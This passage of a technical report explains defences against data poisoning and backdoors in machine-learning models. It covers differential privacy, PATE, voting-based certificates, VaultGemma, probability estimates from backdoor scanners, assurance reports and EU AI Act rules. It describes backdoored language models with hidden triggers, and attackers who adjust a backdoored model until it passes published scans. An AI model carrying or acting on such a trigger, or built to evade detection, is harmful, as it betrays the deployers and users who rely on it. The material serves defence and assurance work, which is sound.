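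This is consistent with the group limit, which compares private models trained with and without poison, whereas Oprea and Jagielski compared private models with ordinary ones. In their experiments, the noise did the most harm to the digits that were easiest to attack. Clipping without noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, beat ordinary training in 60 percent of cases at its best setting, so they think clipping explains much of DP-SGD's success against poison. But an attacker can plan for clipping, as Jagielski and other colleagues did when they designed poison for privacy audits.

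### Splitting the data among teachers

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which works quite differently:

1. Divide the private data among many "teacher" models, so that no two teachers share an example.
2. Have the teachers vote on labels for a separate set of unlabelled pictures.
3. Add noise to the vote counts, and discard pictures on which too few teachers agree.
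4. Train a "student" model on the remaining pictures and release only the student.

The 40,000 private pictures were split among 200 teachers, so each teacher learned from 200. When half of one class was poisoned, only about ten of those 200 carried the trigger. The teachers often disagreed about pictures with the trigger, so requiring them to agree removed many of those pictures from the student's training set. This had little effect on clean accuracy.

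PATE gave its best results without noise, and therefore without a privacy guarantee. Its protection came mainly from splitting the data and requiring agreement among the models trained on each part. Noise also weakened the attack, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

### Guarantees from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same kind of split to guarantee individual predictions. A hash of each example determines its group, so adding a poisoned sample does not move any other example. The developer trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction.

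One poisoned sample affects one group and can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction is therefore safe from k poisoned samples if:

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

If 70 of 100 models vote for one answer and 20 for the runner-up, the gap is 50 votes and the prediction is safe from up to 24 poisoned samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not cause errors in models trained on clean data.

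Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added pictures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine added pictures on CIFAR-10. Harder tasks need more data per model, which leaves fewer models to vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a way to strengthen the guarantee by using each example to train several models. Further gains may be small, because according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), splitting the data among models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

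*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models, which vote on each token. The method can also guarantee that an attacker cannot produce one particular harmful token, which is easier than preventing any change to the output. If the winning token has 60 votes, the runner-up 30 and the harmful token 5, an attacker must change 15 votes to create a tie for first place, but 28 to make the harmful token win. In practical tests, voting reduced attack success rates from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent.

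The main drawback is the computation needed during use, because every model has to run for every token. To guarantee a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the example corpus among them would leave each with about 519 million tokens, enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters by the usual rule of thumb.

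Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, especially if the developer groups the data by contributor. If the developer trained a separate model on each of 50 contractors' data, a dishonest contractor could change only one vote, however many answers they poisoned.

Some newer guarantees combine these methods with differential privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes one that covers limited changes to both the training data and the input. The paper's experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using the guarantee with DP-SGD requires training many models.

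### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee came with considerably lower factual accuracy. The model scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on science topics of 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method.

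VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document, author or website. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's training mix could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. At ε = 2, four poisoned sequences are enough that the group limit no longer rules out any increase in a 0.1 percent chance. A single poisoned page could therefore be enough if the mix included it four times. For 250 documents that each fill one sequence, the limit allows the chance to increase by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷.

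Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that differentially private training means the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. They suggest protecting all of a user's data as one unit when it is clear which data belongs to whom. This would also limit the influence of an attacker with one account, but not of an attacker who can open many.

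Tests of memorisation show the effect of repetition. When Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with about twice as many parameters. Diwan and colleagues did not test poisoned text, but an attacker who puts the same trigger and behaviour into 250 documents also relies on repetition.

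## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to accept a model

A company might have valid signatures, a screened dataset, a clean scan and a passed privacy audit, and still not know whether its model has a backdoor. To decide whether to use the model, it can estimate the chance of a backdoor and work out how much each result should change that estimate.

### How much each result counts

The company can use the same odds calculation as for the privacy audit, multiplying the odds of a backdoor by the likelihood ratio of each new result:

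likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the model has a backdoor ÷ chance of the result if it does not

The evidence makes a backdoor more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99.

The figures in this example are invented. One model in 100 has a backdoor. A scanner catches 80 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean models. A privacy audit passes 91 percent of backdoored models and 90 percent of clean ones. Goto and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for BadNets.

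| Result | Chance if backdoored | Chance if clean | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 80% | 2% | 40 | 29% |
| Scanner finds nothing | 20% | 98% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Model passes the privacy audit | 91% | 90% | 1.01 | 1.01% |

Counting models gives the same answers. Out of 10,000 models, the scanner flags 80 of the 100 with backdoors and 198 of the 9,900 without, so 29 percent of the flagged models have a backdoor. It passes 20 backdoored models and 9,702 clean ones, so about one in 490 of the models that pass has a backdoor.

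### Following up an alarm

A flagged model in this example is still more likely to be clean than backdoored, so the company should investigate before discarding it. Suppose a team tests each suspected trigger on new prompts, and the test confirms 90 percent of the real backdoors and 1 percent of the false alarms. It would confirm 72 of the 80 real backdoors and about two of the 198 false alarms, so a model with a confirmed alarm would have a 97 percent chance of being backdoored.

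If the test does not confirm the alarm, the chance is about 4 percent. That is much lower than 29 percent but still four times the starting chance, so the company should not treat the model as if it had passed the scan.

### Where the figures come from

Nobody knows what share of real models have backdoors. No cases have been publicly reported in widely used open models, which suggests that the initial estimate of the chance of a backdoor should be low for an official release from an established developer. The estimate should be higher for an altered copy from an anonymous account.

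A model that keeps learning from the public can be poisoned after its release. Vassilev and colleagues describe three such incidents, against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-detection service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers knew that the released system would continue to learn, and they supplied the poison then. None of the three attacks planted a backdoor with a hidden trigger, but the same access would help someone who wanted to plant one.

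The table shows how much the starting chance matters, with the same invented scanner:

| Starting chance of a backdoor | After a clean scan | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 10% | 2% | 82% |

A company that cannot choose between two starting figures can do the calculation with both. If both lead to the same decision, it does not need to choose between them.

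The scanner's error rates are uncertain too. The chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan depends mostly on how many backdoors the scanner misses. If it caught 50 percent of them instead of 80, that chance would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. The chance after an alarm depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the scanner flagged 20 percent of clean models instead of 2, the chance after an alarm would fall from 29 to 4 percent, while the chance after a clean scan would hardly change.

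A tester would have to scan about 150 clean models without a single false alarm to be 95 percent confident that a scanner's false positive rate is below 2 percent. Microsoft's test for fixed outputs included only 13 clean models.

### Why results from similar scanners do not multiply

Suppose the company runs a second scanner with the same error rates, and it also finds nothing. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 0.04 percent. Multiplying them is correct only if the scanners make their mistakes independently.

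Two scanners that both look for a fixed output tend to miss the same backdoors, such as those that insert a different security hole each time. If the second scanner misses all 20 of the backdoored models that the first one missed, a clean result from it leaves the chance that a model is backdoored at about 0.2 percent.

Alarms have the same problem. If two scanners were independent, alarms from both would raise the chance that the model is backdoored from 1 percent to 94 percent. But both might react to the same harmless, repetitive phrase. Suppose that, among models the first scanner flags, the second also flags 90 percent of the backdoored ones and 80 percent of the clean ones. Its alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1, and the chance after two alarms is 31 percent, barely more than after one alarm.

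The right ratio for the second scanner takes the first result into account:

ratio for the second result = chance of it if backdoored, given the first result ÷ chance of it if clean, given the first result

To estimate how often a second scanner catches backdoors that the first one misses, testers have to run both scanners on the same models. They need a large collection of backdoored models, because a scanner that catches 80 percent of backdoors will miss only about 20 in every 100, and the estimate can use only those 20.

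Checks that examine different things, such as a signature check and a trigger scan, are more likely to fail independently. But a screen for odd words in the training data and a scan for odd words in the model could both miss a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary topic.

### An attacker who knows the scanner

An attacker can privately run a published scanner on a backdoored model, change the model until it passes, and only then release it. If every attacker did this successfully, all backdoored models would pass, along with 98 percent of clean ones. The likelihood ratio of a passing scan would be 1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02, so the chance of a backdoor would stay at about 1 percent.

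If only half of the attackers did it, 60 of the 100 backdoored models would pass, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would be about 0.6 percent. This is three times the original estimate, even though the scanner is the same.

A scanner's error rate on old attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against a competent attacker. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own proposed defences. They note that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack the designers did not foresee. A company should give more weight to a scanner that has survived such attempts. The company can also keep some of its test prompts and suspected triggers secret, so that attackers cannot test their attacks against them.

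### From a probability to a decision

Whether a 0.2 percent chance of a backdoor is acceptable depends on what the backdoor could do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that using a model would save a company $50,000 and that a backdoor would cost it $5 million. The model is worth using if:

chance of a backdoor × $5 million < $50,000

The chance must therefore be below 1 percent. After a clean scan, the expected loss is about $10,000, so the company should accept the model. After an alarm, the expected loss is about $1.4 million.

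Suppose the model will work as an agent with access to the company's bank accounts, and a backdoor could cost $100 million. The chance of a backdoor would have to be below 0.05 percent, so one clean scan would no longer be enough. The company would need a second result about as informative as the first, from a check that does not miss the same backdoors.

Limiting the damage may be easier. If a person has to approve every large payment, the possible loss might fall back to $5 million, and the clean scan would be enough again. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted parts of a system and designing applications so that an attacker who controls the output can do less harm. This approach also helps against backdoors that no scanner can find.

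Comparing average losses is appropriate if the company could survive the worst outcome. Otherwise, it should require a lower chance that the model is compromised than this formula gives.

### What an assurance report can claim

A company that relies on someone else's checks may receive an assurance report, in which the testers state their claims about a model and their reasons for them. The table lists some common claims.

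| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The training data is the data that reviewers approved | Hashes from the time of the review, kept under separate control, that match the files used in training | That the reviewers caught all the poison, or that the weights came only from this data |
| The weights are the ones the publisher released | A valid signature that covers every file, and a matching hash at deployment | That the publisher was honest and kept its credentials safe |
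| The data screen catches certain types of poison | Results for each type on planted samples, and a false positive rate | That an attacker would use one of those types |
| The scan found no trigger of a known type | The scanner's version and settings, the behaviours it checked for, and its error rates | That the model has no other type of trigger, or that nobody trained it to pass this scan |
| A known trigger no longer works | Failed attempts on hundreds of prompts, both before and after further training | That the model has no second backdoor |
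| Individual records do not leak | The attacks, the level of access, the records and canaries tested, and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate | That other attacks would fail or that other records are safe. It provides almost no evidence about poisoning. |
| Training was differentially private | The proven ε and δ, what counts as one example, and a review of the code | That the model can resist more than a few poisoned samples |

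Some of these claims are too broad. Testers could report that three named attacks recovered none of 5,000 canaries, rather than claim that "individual records do not leak".

A publisher's statement that its model has no backdoor has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because honest and dishonest publishers would both make it. Evidence that the buyer or an independent tester can reproduce is much stronger.

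The report should give the hash of the exact model the testers examined, so that a buyer can tell whether someone has since fine-tuned or quantized it.

### What official texts ask for

For predictive models, such as image classifiers, the 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation and membership inference as a privacy compromise. For generative models, such as chatbots, it lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, but membership inference only under privacy. Listing backdoor poisoning under privacy fits the evidence that an attacker can use a backdoor to steal data.

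For backdoors in predictive models, the taxonomy's defences are cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, inspecting the model, and using training methods with certified guarantees. It recommends privacy audits for a different purpose, to check differentially private training. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, and it deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system.

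The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring or in medical devices. Where appropriate, developers will have to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and attacks on confidentiality, among other things. The article does not require a particular detection rate or test. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which describes someone who poisons a public dataset better than a company that plants a backdoor in its own product.

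These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets two dates:

- *2 December 2027* for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that identify people from biometric data.
- *2 August 2028* for systems that are high-risk because they are, or help to keep safe, certain regulated products.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

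The detailed standards are also late. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had been published, on quality management.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rules is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which two European standards bodies published for comment in May, has separate clauses for testing resistance to poisoning and testing confidentiality, and counts membership inference as an attack on confidentiality. A developer following this structure could not use a privacy audit as its poisoning test. The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, but states that its measures cannot guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably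 attainable, a developer can use another and justify the choice in writing.

Data protection guidance has a narrower scope. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant. The Board's examples of relevant tests include membership inference, reproduction of training text, and attempts to reconstruct the data, none of which tests for poisoning.

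A hospital supplier whose high-risk system was trained on patient records might have to satisfy both sets of rules. It could use the same leakage tests for both, because Article 15 also covers confidentiality, but it would need separate evidence about poisoning.
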